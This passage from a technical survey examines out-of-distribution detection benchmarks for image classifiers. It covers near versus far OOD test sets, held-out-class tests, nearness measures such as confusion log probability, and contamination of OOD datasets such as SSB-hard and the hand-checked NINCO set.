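The cartoons might be easier to detect simply because they are further from the training data. To check this, the researchers split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, by the images' distance from their nearest ImageNet neighbours. They measured distance using a separate network trained without labels on another image collection. At similar distances, ViM, Energy and ReAct still detected the ImageNet-R images more easily. For Energy, a line fitted to the AUROCs starts at about 0.86 for ImageNet-R and about 0.77 for ImageNet-OOD. For MSP, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

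A network with random weights hasn't learned any distribution, so detectors run on it should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on every test set. Across five such networks, detectors did score about 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD. But they flagged blurred ImageNet images as OOD and scored noisy ones as more in-distribution than the originals. An untrained network can therefore "detect" some kinds of covariate shift from image statistics alone. The detectors also scored ImageNet-R as in-distribution, so the scores don't always shift in the same direction as they do with trained networks.

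Even the small gain of Max-Logit on ImageNet-OOD is less useful than it looks. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the AUROC splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot A_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \cdot A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $A_{\text{right}}$ compares the OOD images with the ID images that the classifier gets right, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ compares them with those it gets wrong. For MSP, $A_{\text{right}}$ is 0.869 and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 0.547. For Max-Logit, they are 0.863 and 0.618. At 76% accuracy, the overall values are about 0.792 for MSP and 0.804 for Max-Logit. All of Max-Logit's gain comes from accepting more of the images that the network misclassifies, which a safety check should reject.

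These results cover only convolutional networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that feature-based detectors do much better than MSP when the network is a pretrained ViT. They tested on NINCO, a set of natural OOD photographs that they had checked individually. Newer detectors can therefore outperform MSP on clean data with some networks, though NINCO draws on several sources and may contain more covariate shift than ImageNet-OOD.

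### Should a detector flag a cartoon of a dog?

The results in the last column of the table are failures only if a detector should accept cartoons of familiar classes, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

Ahmed and Courville argue that a model should cope with changes such as a different camera or stronger compression, and flag only changes in meaning. Zhang and colleagues take the same position in the "full-spectrum" setting of OpenOOD v1.5. This setting keeps the usual OOD sets but adds three covariate-shifted datasets to the ID side: ImageNet-R; ImageNet-C, which has corruptions such as blur and noise; and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected sample of the same classes. A blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog, and Zhang and colleagues argue that rejecting it stops the classifier from giving an answer that may well be right.

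Most detectors do much worse in this setting. On the harder OOD sets for ImageNet, MSP falls from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other methods also drop by more than 0.10. MOS, which groups the classes into broader categories, drops the least, from 0.729 to 0.662.

Other benchmarks count the same kind of image as OOD. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky trace this practice to a 2020 paper on Generalized ODIN, a successor to ODIN. Anirudh and Thiagarajan use a benchmark, also from 2020, that pairs ordinary ImageNet photographs as ID images with strongly blurred ones as OOD images. AMP reaches an AUROC of 0.991 on it, compared with 0.934 for an ordinary network. They also vary the strength of the blur and expect more strongly blurred images to be easier to detect. Under OpenOOD's rules, separating sharp images of dogs from blurred ones this well would be a serious fault.

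Classifiers often get shifted images wrong, which weakens the case for accepting all of them. In the full-spectrum setting, the standard network's accuracy on the ID images falls from 76.2% to 54.4%. A detector that accepts all of these images, as the benchmark requires, lets through a wrong answer almost half the time. But rejecting them all would discard the 54.4% that the network classifies correctly.

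A third approach, called failure detection, counts an image as ID if the classifier gets it right and as OOD otherwise. This is the most sensible of the three for someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer. It also favours MSP, the oldest method. With ImageNet-R as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD data, MSP scores 0.761 and Max-Logit 0.689. The newer detectors reject too many correct answers. With the threshold set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP discards 42% of the ImageNet-R images that the network classifies correctly, Energy discards 61%, and ViM 69%.

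The drawback is that the labels depend on the classifier. The same cartoon can be ID for one network and OOD for another, so researchers have to relabel the test set for every model. The definition also doesn't apply to a generative model trained without labels, because it makes no class predictions. Whether an image is OOD for such a model again depends on the model's purpose. In Ahmed and Courville's example, a kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should still recognise the bed.

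## Are test sets close to the training data better?

A model's purpose also affects which unfamiliar images it is likely to receive. People who use an app to identify wild plants and animals will eventually photograph a species missing from its training data, but they have little reason to photograph a house number. Ahmed and Courville use similar examples to argue for harder tests. A camera trap should alert wardens to an invasive species instead of recording it as a native one. A diagnosis tool should detect a disease that wasn't in its training data, and a self-driving car should detect a new type of vehicle that may move in unexpected ways. In each case, the unfamiliar category resembles the known ones, so a near-OOD set is the more realistic test.

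Far-OOD sets have also become so easy that they no longer show which of two good detectors is better. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) noted that scores on some benchmarks had passed 99%, and that a rise from 99.2% to 99.4% no longer meant much.

CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 left more room for improvement than CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. HyperAI's leaderboard for CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 lists an AUROC of 0.783 for a method from 2020. In 2021, Fort and colleagues reached about 0.96 with vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and 0.980 with their largest model. By then, the best scores on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN were already above 0.995.

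### Near and far scores in 2026

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, tested a detector called InterNeg on both kinds of set. It uses CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with text from 400 million captioned images. InterNeg compares an image with the names of the ID classes and with thousands of "negative" texts, which are words that fit none of those classes. Write $s_i$ for the image's (scaled) similarity to the $i$-th class name and $n_j$ for its similarity to the $j$-th negative text. The score is

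$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}}{\sum_i e^{s_i} + \sum_j e^{n_j}}$$

and a low value means OOD. These are the AUROCs:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 0.918, TinyImageNet 0.985 | MNIST 1.000, SVHN 1.000, Textures 0.996, Places365 0.976 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 0.842, TinyImageNet 0.867 | MNIST 1.000, SVHN 0.994, Textures 0.968, Places365 0.894 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard 0.802, NINCO 0.842 | iNaturalist 0.997, Textures 0.967, OpenImage-O 0.937 |

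Results on SVHN and MNIST leave almost no room to measure improvement here. On ImageNet's near sets, InterNeg's average FPR95 is 65%, which means that at the usual threshold it accepts about two thirds of the OOD images as in-distribution, compared with 17% on the far sets.

The next table compares detectors on the ImageNet benchmark. MCM is roughly MSP applied to CLIP. NegLabel and AdaNeg are earlier detectors that use negative texts.

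| Detector | Training data of the network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | ImageNet | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ASH with AugMix | ImageNet | 0.822 | 0.961 |
| MCM | 400 million captioned images | 0.601 | 0.848 |
| NegLabel | 400 million captioned images | 0.752 | 0.949 |
| AdaNeg | 400 million captioned images | 0.767 | 0.964 |
| InterNeg | 400 million captioned images | 0.822 | 0.967 |

InterNeg beats AdaNeg by 0.055 on the near sets but by only 0.003 on the far sets. All three detectors score nearly the same on the far sets, which is good evidence for the argument about saturation.

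The table gives less support to the idea that pretraining has solved the near-OOD problem. ASH, which removes most of a network's late activations before computing the logits, does as well on the near sets as InterNeg, even though it uses an ordinary ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues label the row "ASH", but its figures match those Zhang and colleagues report for ASH combined with AugMix, a training method that mixes altered copies of each image. Without AugMix, ASH scores 0.782 on the near sets.

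Pretraining also makes scores from different years hard to compare. InterNeg scores 0.842 on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, well below what Fort and colleagues reached five years earlier. Their transformers were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100's training images, whereas InterNeg leaves CLIP unchanged and uses only 16 training images per class to choose its negative texts. InterNeg also adapts during the test by turning images that look clearly OOD into extra negative texts. Its near-OOD average on ImageNet therefore depends slightly on the order of the test images, and ranged from 0.815 to 0.826 over five orders.

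In all these cases, the classifier's labels exclude the OOD classes, but the network's training data may include them. CLIP's training data probably contains most of the kinds of animals and objects in these test sets. This overlap hardly matters if the goal is a working detector, but it does matter for studying how a network responds to kinds of things that were absent from its training data.

Some papers make near-OOD performance hard to find. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung et al., 2026) averages the near and far sets together in its main results. On ImageNet, which has two near sets and three far ones in the benchmark, it lists ASH at 0.887. Plain ASH scores 0.782 on the near sets and 0.957 on the far sets, which gives the same average, $(2 \times 0.782 + 3 \times 0.957)/5 = 0.887$. The far sets make up three fifths of the weight for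 ImageNet and two thirds for the CIFAR datasets. The best variant of the paper's own detector, FOLD, averages 0.883 on ImageNet, but quite different near-OOD scores could produce that average.

### Holding out a class

Ahmed and Courville propose a test that needs no second dataset. For a dataset with ten classes, they propose removing one, training a classifier on the other nine, and testing whether the detector flags the missing class. They then repeat this for each of the other classes and average the results.

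They assume an object recognition setting, where a detector should respond to the object and not to the camera. Switching to a second dataset usually changes both, whereas a class held out of training comes from the same collection as the other classes, with much the same cameras, framing and compression. They would also like subtler tests, such as showing a liger to a classifier trained only on lions and tigers, which should split its confidence evenly between the two. They settled for holding out whole classes because images for the subtler tests take careful work to collect.

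They advise against the opposite arrangement, in which one class is ID and all the others are OOD. They argue that people who really need a model of a single class usually want to find subtle variations of that object rather than distinguish it from very different ones.

Unknown classes are rare in practice, which affects average precision but not AUROC. Suppose a detector flags half of the OOD images and 5% of the ID images. With equal numbers of each, about 91% of the images it flags are OOD. With one OOD image for every 99 ID images, only about 9% are, but the AUROC is the same in both cases.

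The table gives the average precision of MSP for each held-out class in CIFAR-10 and STL-10. STL-10 has similar classes but far fewer labelled training images. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Held-out class | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 43.3% | 19.2% |
| Car | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| Bird | 46.6% | 29.1% |
| Cat | 38.1% | 25.2% |
| Deer | 49.1% | 24.3% |
| Dog | 25.4% | 23.4% |
| Frog | 40.9% | – |
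| Monkey | – | 23.7% |
| Horse | 36.2% | 21.3% |
| Ship | 28.4% | 14.6% |
| Truck | 27.2% | 15.4% |
| Average | 34.9% | 21.1% |

These are poor results for classifiers that correctly label 96% of images from the known CIFAR-10 classes. Results are worst for cars, probably because the network was trained on trucks and classifies cars as trucks with high confidence.

Many of the practical examples need finer distinctions than car versus truck, so Ahmed and Courville also built five small datasets from ImageNet. They chose from the twenty largest groups in ImageNet's hierarchy, with practical uses in mind, and inspected the images. They rejected beetles because the labels for leaf beetles and ladybugs seemed to overlap. Each class has about 1,300 training images and 50 test images.

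| Group | Classes | Guessing | MSP | ODIN | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% | 85.1% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% | 77.2% |
| Colubrid snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% | 69.7% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% | 68.4% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% | 88.2% |

The raw percentages are not comparable between groups, because guessing scores higher when there are fewer classes. MSP scores 2.9 times as high as guessing on hounds but only 1.3 times as high on spiders. Spiders also have the lowest classification accuracy. A classifier that confuses the spiders it was trained on is unlikely to distinguish a new one, so part of the low score is due to the classifier rather than the detector.

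These tests can also show which kinds of training help. When Ahmed and Courville trained the network to also predict how far they had rotated each image, MSP's average on CIFAR-10 rose from 34.9% to 40.2%. For cats it rose from 38.1% to 53.1%. Classification accuracy rose by less than one point. On the five ImageNet groups, the extra task added at most 1.7 points. A method that helps a network detect an unknown cat among vehicles and other animals may therefore do little to help it detect an unknown breed of hound among other hounds.

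### Where one class ends and another begins

Near-OOD sets lack the main advantage of far-OOD sets, which is that people rarely doubt the labels. The closer the OOD classes are to the ID classes, the more likely some OOD images are to show an ID class, and even a held-out class can appear in the training images of other classes. More careful checking can fix some of these errors. A harder problem is that two people can agree on exactly what an image shows and still disagree about whether it is OOD.

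*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives the example of viceroy butterflies, which are not an ImageNet class. They look almost the same as monarch butterflies, which are an ImageNet class, apart from a black line across the viceroy's hindwing. All 525 classifiers in the study labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

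Galil and colleagues keep viceroys as extremely hard OOD images by default, because they are a different species from monarchs, but let users exclude them. They treat some manufactured objects the same way. For example, someone who knew neither game could easily confuse a cue ball with a ping-pong ball in a photograph.

Whether it is a mistake to accept a viceroy as a monarch depends on the task. It is a mistake in a survey of butterfly species, but hardly one in an app that sorts holiday photographs. Training photographs of monarchs don't show whether the name also covers viceroys. A benchmark full of such pairs therefore partly tests whether a detector's class boundaries happen to match those chosen by the people who named the classes.

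This objection is strongest against the finest distinctions. People can tell a car from a truck without expert knowledge, and MSP did badly on that distinction too.

### One split or many

The results for individual classes show why Ahmed and Courville discourage a single fixed choice of held-out classes. On CIFAR-10, MSP scores 49.1% when deer are held out but only 14.1% when cars are. The choice can also change which method does better. ODIN beats MSP on average, but does slightly worse when the held-out class is cars or dogs in CIFAR-10, or monkeys, ships or trucks in STL-10. The two CIFAR-10 differences are within the variation between training runs, but the three STL-10 differences are larger.

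Averaging over many splits takes a lot of compute, though. Holding out each CIFAR-10 class in turn takes ten training runs, and doing the same for ImageNet would take a thousand. Park and colleagues tune their detector by simulating held-out classes without retraining. They take an ID image, set the logit of its true class to minus infinity, and treat the result as if it came from an unknown class. But the network has still learned features for that class, so this can't replace a real held-out-class test.

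Researchers in open-set recognition, a closely related field, usually train on some classes of a dataset, test on the rest, and average the results over a few random splits. CIFAR-10, for instance, is split into six known classes and four unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues accept that this suits near-OOD detection, but object that it makes the problem smaller, since a six-class classifier is even less like a real application than a ten-class one. They prefer to train on the whole dataset and use a second one from the same source for OOD testing. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, look similar because both come from the larger Tiny Images collection. A drawback is that everyone then uses the same fixed split.

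### Confusion log probability

So far, "near" has rested on people's judgement. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of nearness, the confusion log probability (CLP). It counts an OOD dataset as near if ordinary classifiers tend to confuse its images with ID classes.

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, use a version that gives one value for each ID class $k$. Let $p^j(k \mid x)$ be the probability that classifier $j$ gives to class $k$ for image $x$. First average over the $N$ classifiers, then over the OOD images $D$, and take the logarithm:

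$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p^j(k \mid x), \qquad \text{CLP}_k = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} c_k(x)\right)$$

Suppose the ID classes are cats and dogs, and the OOD dataset consists of two pictures of wolves. The classifiers on average give the first picture a probability of 0.30 for dog and 0.01 for cat, and the second 0.10 for dog and 0.01 for cat. The averages are 0.20 for dog and 0.01 for cat, so the CLP is $\log 0.20 \approx -1.6$ for dogs and $\log 0.01 \approx -4.6$ for cats. Wolves are near to dogs and much further from cats. (Adding the averages before taking the logarithm gives a single value for the pair, here $\log 0.21 \approx -1.56$.)

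In this example, the remaining probability goes to a third class, wolf, so the classifiers must be trained on the OOD classes as well. Keshtmand and colleagues' values imply the same. If their classifiers had been trained only on MNIST's ten digits, the ten average probabilities would add up to 1, so at least one would be 0.1 or more, and the highest CLP would be at least $-2.3$. For MNIST vs FashionMNIST, the highest CLP is $-7.15$. CLP is therefore a measure for benchmark builders who have labelled OOD images to train on.

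They report the lowest and highest values over the ID classes for each pair and set a cut-off at $-6.5$. A pair is far if both values are below the cut-off, near if both are above it, and a mixture otherwise. One of the pairs includes KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in MNIST's format.

| Dataset pair | Lowest CLP | Highest CLP | Group by the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | −4.80 | −3.53 | Near |
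| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | −7.74 | −4.94 | Mixed |
| KMNIST vs MNIST | −6.87 | −6.03 | Mixed |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | −7.25 | −6.27 | Mixed |
| MNIST vs FashionMNIST | −7.26 | −7.15 | Far |
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | −7.43 | −7.23 | Far |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | −9.08 | −7.52 | Far |

The order is mostly sensible, but Keshtmand and colleagues chose the cut-off by hand to separate the datasets. They call CIFAR-10 vs SVHN far in their discussion, even though it falls on both sides of the cut-off. FashionMNIST vs MNIST, a hard pair for generative models, comes out clearly far, but CLP measures only what classifiers confuse.

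One cut-off also can't work for datasets with different numbers of classes. Suppose OOD images receive a total probability of 10% for the ID classes, spread evenly. With ten ID classes, each gets 1% and the CLP is $-4.6$, which counts as near. With a hundred, each gets 0.1% and the CLP is $-6.9$, which counts as far, even though the total confusion is the same. This may partly explain why CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 looks further than CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100.

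### Distance in WordNet

Measuring the distance between classes without a classifier avoids favouring any particular classifier. The Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues introduced in 2022, ranks classes from ImageNet-21K by their distance from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in the WordNet tree. The distance between two classes depends on the number of links between them. The path from "brown bear" to "polar bear" has two links, one up to "bear" and one down, while the path from "brown bear" to "teapot" goes much higher up the tree. SSB-hard, the hard part of the benchmark, has 49,000 images in 980 classes that are close to the ID ones.

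Distance in the WordNet tree can be misleading because it reflects meaning rather than appearance. A dolphin is closer to a bear than to a shark in the tree, because dolphins and bears are both mammals, but an image network is much more likely to confuse it with the shark. The number of links between two classes also depends on how finely people have divided each branch, so two links may separate very similar classes in one part of the tree and quite different ones in another.

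### Difficulty levels for each model

Galil and colleagues take the opposite approach and let each model determine what is hard for it. They start with the classes in ImageNet-21K, remove those that are also in ImageNet or directly above or below an ImageNet class in the hierarchy, and drop any with fewer than 200 images. For each remaining class, they run the model on 150 images and average its confidence:

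$$s(\text{class}) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150} \kappa(x_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the detector's score, usually MSP. The more confident the model is about a class it has never learned, the harder that class is to detect. They sort the classes by $s$ and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list. Eleven positions of the window, from easiest to hardest, become difficulty levels 0 to 10. They test on another 50 images from each class, so a class can't look hard just because its first 150 images happened to be unusual.

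They do this separately for each model because of a problem with ImageNet-O, an earlier test set made from images that ResNet-50 with MSP failed to detect as out-of-distribution. Every other model they tested does better on ImageNet-O than ResNet-50 does. The test set consists mostly of ResNet-50's mistakes, so using it to compare ResNet-50 with other models is unfair.

On the new benchmarks, every model's AUROC falls as the level rises and is close to chance at level 10. This is partly by design, since level 10 contains the classes the model is most confident about. The levels are more useful for choosing a test that suits the application. The middle levels may be enough for an entertainment app, while a medical system needs to handle the hardest.

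Zhang and colleagues object that each detector is then tested on different images. Suppose one network confuses viceroys with monarchs and another confuses ping-pong balls with cue balls. At the hardest level, the first network is tested on butterflies and the second on balls. Their scores can show which network does worse on its own hardest images, but not which handles butterflies or balls better. The same problem arises when two detectors run on one network. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the method needs a lot of computation, because every new combination of network and detector has to process nearly all of ImageNet-21K.

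Galil and colleagues argue that their framework can still compare models, and it can when the question is how bad each model's worst classes are. The more common question is which detector is better on the same data, and for that Zhang and colleagues are right that the detectors should be tested on the same images.

### OpenOOD's near and far groups

Most papers now avoid measuring nearness themselves and use the groups in OpenOOD v1.5. These follow two different rules.

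For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the content of the images decides. The near group consists of the other CIFAR dataset and TinyImageNet, which show specific objects, as the ID images do. The far group consists of digits, textures and scenes, which differ in both meaning and low-level statistics. This rule doesn't depend on any detector, so it leaves open whether near sets are harder. The AUROCs show that they aren't always:

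| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.750 | 0.817 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the three detectors that use only the network's outputs do slightly worse on the far sets. The two that use its features still do worse on the near sets, but not compared with every far set. In Keshtmand and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-100 classifier with the Mahalanobis score reached 0.731 against CIFAR-10 but 0.656 against handwritten digits. People can easily tell a digit from a photograph, but the classifier's training didn't require it to learn that difference.

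Zhang and colleagues decided that ImageNet's 1,000 diverse classes made it too hard to define near and far by content, so they grouped the test sets by how well detectors performed on them. Detectors scored low on SSB-hard and NINCO, which became the near group, while iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O became the far group.

This second rule is circular. Zhang and colleagues cite the large gap between near and far AUROCs as a sign that the two groups differ in difficulty, but they had sorted the sets into those groups by difficulty. They also find that progress on the near group has been slower, and suggest that earlier researchers concentrated on far-OOD data. That may be true, but test sets on which existing detectors had made little progress were bound to end up in the near group.

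The groups are still a useful summary of which sets are hard. InterNeg was not used in the sorting and has a very different network, yet it also performs worse on both near sets than on all three far ones. But calling NINCO near doesn't explain a low score on it, because NINCO was placed in the near group for its low scores. A test set could also look hard for a bad reason, such as containing images of ID classes.

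A dataset's label can change from near-OOD to far-OOD even if its images don't. The first version of OpenOOD defined near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in meaning. Its far-OOD group for ImageNet contained Textures, MNIST and SVHN, but not iNaturalist or OpenImage-O, which version 1.5 added. A far-OOD average from 2022 and one from 2026 can therefore come from quite different tests. If a future detector struggled with photographs of plants, that would be grounds for moving iNaturalist back.

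## How often are supposed out-of-distribution test data not out-of-distribution?

SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, may be hard partly because some of its images aren't OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as ID if it showed any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background, and ignored images they couldn't decide about. The last two columns give the scores a perfect detector would get if the ID images in each test set scored like ordinary ID images.

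| OOD test set | Images showing an ImageNet class | Lowest possible FPR95 | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% | 0.70 |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% | 0.72 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 51% | 0.73 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% | 0.79 |
| COOD (Galil and colleagues) | 38.2% | 36% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 30% | 0.84 |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% | 26% | 0.87 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% | 0.87 |
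| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% | 0.90 |
| Textures without four categories | 20.0% | 19% | 0.90 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% | 0.99 |

With 400 images, the sampling error is about ±5 percentage points for the worst sets and under ±2 for the best. The order of the top three is uncertain, but they clearly differ from the bottom two.

### Overlapping names and stray objects

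Some of the contamination comes from classes that overlap with ImageNet classes by definition. Places consists of 50 categories from Places365 that were thought to be absent from ImageNet. But "hayfield" overlaps with the ImageNet class "hay" and "cornfield" with "corn", and most "underwater" pictures show a coral reef or a scuba diver, which are also ImageNet classes. Species contains photographs of 1,316 species, and its largest group, fungi, mostly overlaps with the ImageNet class "mushroom".

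The rest comes from objects in the pictures that the labels don't mention. A picture labelled "sky" may contain a plane, and a picture of a table knife often includes a plate. Comparing lists of class names would not reveal these objects.

The Textures dataset gives a rough idea of how much contamination comes from categories that match ImageNet classes and how much comes from ImageNet objects in other categories. Its images are labelled by pattern. An earlier team removed four patterns that match ImageNet classes, such as "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", but this only lowered the contamination from 25.6% to 20.0%. Many pictures in one of the remaining patterns, "striped", show zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

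Choosing classes far from ImageNet's in the WordNet tree doesn't help much either. SSB-easy's classes are further from ImageNet's than SSB-hard's are, yet its measured contamination is higher. In test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, WordNet's links also miss some overlaps with ImageNet. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the tree, but most of its pictures show German shepherds, which are an ImageNet class. After Galil and colleagues filtered their classes by these links, 38.2% of the images still showed an ImageNet class.

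CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also overlap. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort et al., 2021), which reported high scores on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, matched CIFAR-10 images with the most similar CIFAR-100 images according to its network. Some vehicle and animal classes overlapped in meaning, which limits any model's score on this pair.

### What contamination does to the scores

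Write $p$ for the share of the test set that is really ID, $a$ for the share of those images that the detector accepts, and $f$ for its true FPR95 on the rest. The measured FPR95 is then

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

If the contaminating images score like ordinary ID images, even a perfect detector ($f = 0$) accepts 95% of them, because FPR95 sets the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. Its measured FPR95 on Species is therefore $0.57 \times 0.95 \approx 54\%$, which would look bad to anyone who trusted the labels. Its AUROC can be at most $1 - p/2$, because it ranks contaminating images against ID images no better than chance.

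Real detectors can beat these limits by rejecting ID images. InterNeg's AUROC on SSB-hard was 0.802, slightly above the limit of 0.792. On Textures it was 0.967, far above the limit for either version of the set, so InterNeg must rate many of the contaminating images as less in-distribution than ordinary ImageNet photographs. Failing to recognize a zebra from a close-up of its stripes is understandable, but on this benchmark it raises the detector's score.

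The next table gives the FPR95 of two detectors on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, before and after Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminating and doubtful images from their samples.

| OOD test set | MSP, before | MSP, after | Mahalanobis, before | Mahalanobis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 39.9% | 58.3% | 32.0% |
| Species | 66.2% | 40.7% | 49.5% | 16.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 35.2% | 36.1% | 10.2% | 10.1% |
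| iNaturalist plants | 15.2% | 14.1% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

On Places, the two detectors looked about equally bad until the cleaning revealed a gap of eight points. The better detector gained more on Species as well. The formula explains why, since subtracting $f$ from both sides gives

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} - f = p\,(a - f)$$

The penalty grows with $a - f$, which measures how well the detector separates ID images from OOD ones. The penalty is zero for a useless detector, which accepts both kinds equally often, and largest for a perfect one.

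The Species results, converted back to counts, show that the Mahalanobis score accepted 198 of the 400 images as in-distribution (ID). Of those, 170 showed an ImageNet class, so about 86% of its apparent mistakes were correct. It accepted 75% of all the images that showed an ImageNet class, and MSP accepted 86%, both below the 95% expected for ordinary ID images.

When a supposedly out-of-distribution image contains an ImageNet object, the benchmark can also penalise a stronger network for recognising it. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a desert road with a pole beside it. A ViT recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and was confident enough to accept the image as in-distribution. ResNet-50 recognised nothing with confidence and rejected it. The benchmark counted the ViT as wrong and ResNet-50 as right. In another picture, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges.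 The ViT correctly identified the oranges, while ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was again counted as right.

ID images in an OOD test set can make the better model score worse. Suppose a strong model accepts 90% of the ID images in Species and 20% of the true OOD images, while a weak one accepts 50% and 40%. The strong model's measured FPR95 is $0.57 \times 0.9 + 0.43 \times 0.2 \approx 60\%$, and the weak model's is about 46%. The problem will also get worse as models improve, because later networks may recognize objects that are too small or hidden for today's.

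All of this depends on treating a background object as ID content. Someone who wants the classifier to name the main subject would prefer it to reject the flying fox image, even though the image also contains oranges. But an ImageNet classifier that answers "orange" has correctly identified an object in the image, so a test meant to catch confident wrong answers shouldn't count that as an error.

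### Checking every image by hand

Automatic filtering can't reliably remove images that contain ID objects, because a program that could find those objects in difficult images could already do the task the test set is meant to evaluate. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore checked every image in NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) themselves. The dataset has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and 35 of the classes come from Species. The others come from collections of food, household and nursing-home objects, from Places and ImageNet-21K, and from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist.

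They first decided whether each candidate class was outside ImageNet, using WordNet's definitions, iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia. Then they looked at each image. Because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, the screen also showed a ViT's top five predictions. They deleted images in which an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible, and images that didn't show the OOD class at all, such as photos of animal tracks.

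They left out doubtful images. An ImageNet class can have several names, and an OOD image must not fit any of them. The orangutan class, for example, includes both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The second name refers only to the Bornean species, but a Sumatran orangutan still fits the first, so it can't serve as OOD. Northern elephant seals can serve as OOD because they clearly differ from the ImageNet class "sea lion", for example in having no external ears.

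This makes the labels about as trustworthy as such labels get, but the selection of classes has its own biases. The researchers say they didn't choose the classes at random, since nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might be shown. They looked for varied, challenging classes. More than half are living things, because so many came from Species. The average result depends heavily on this choice. The best detector they tested, the Mahalanobis score on a ViT, has a mean FPR95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes, but 98% on Galápagos fur seals and 0% on California pitcher plants. Without the five hardest classes, the mean would be about 22%.

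Leaving out doubtful images also removes the cases on which people and models are most likely to disagree. The ViT's suggestions help people notice objects that a ViT recognises, so any remaining ID objects are probably ones that a ViT tends to miss.

The fur seals, however, seem to be a fair test. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, labelled 92% of them correctly. A classifier can therefore tell the two kinds of animal apart in these photographs, but the ImageNet detectors failed to do so.

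Bitterwolf and colleagues also released the 2,715 images that remained after they cleaned samples from eleven older datasets. Researchers can use these to check whether a result on Places, for example, holds up after images of in-distribution objects such as hay and corn are removed.

### A trained class labelled OOD

Contamination can also occur when the test images are correctly labelled but the detector has been fitted to the class it is supposed to flag. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found an example in a document benchmark. The detector switched off random sets of the network's attention heads, recorded how the output changed, and measured how far those changes were from the changes on the ID training data. Its AUROC was 0.326, well below chance.

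The cause was the choice of OOD class. To make a hard near-OOD test, memos had been labelled OOD, although the network had trained on memos and they were still in the data used to fit the detector. The detector correctly treated them as familiar. These are the AUROCs before and after retraining the network and refitting the detectors without memos, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Memos in the fitting data | Memos removed |
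|---|---|---|
| Head-masking detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier trained on the OOD labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

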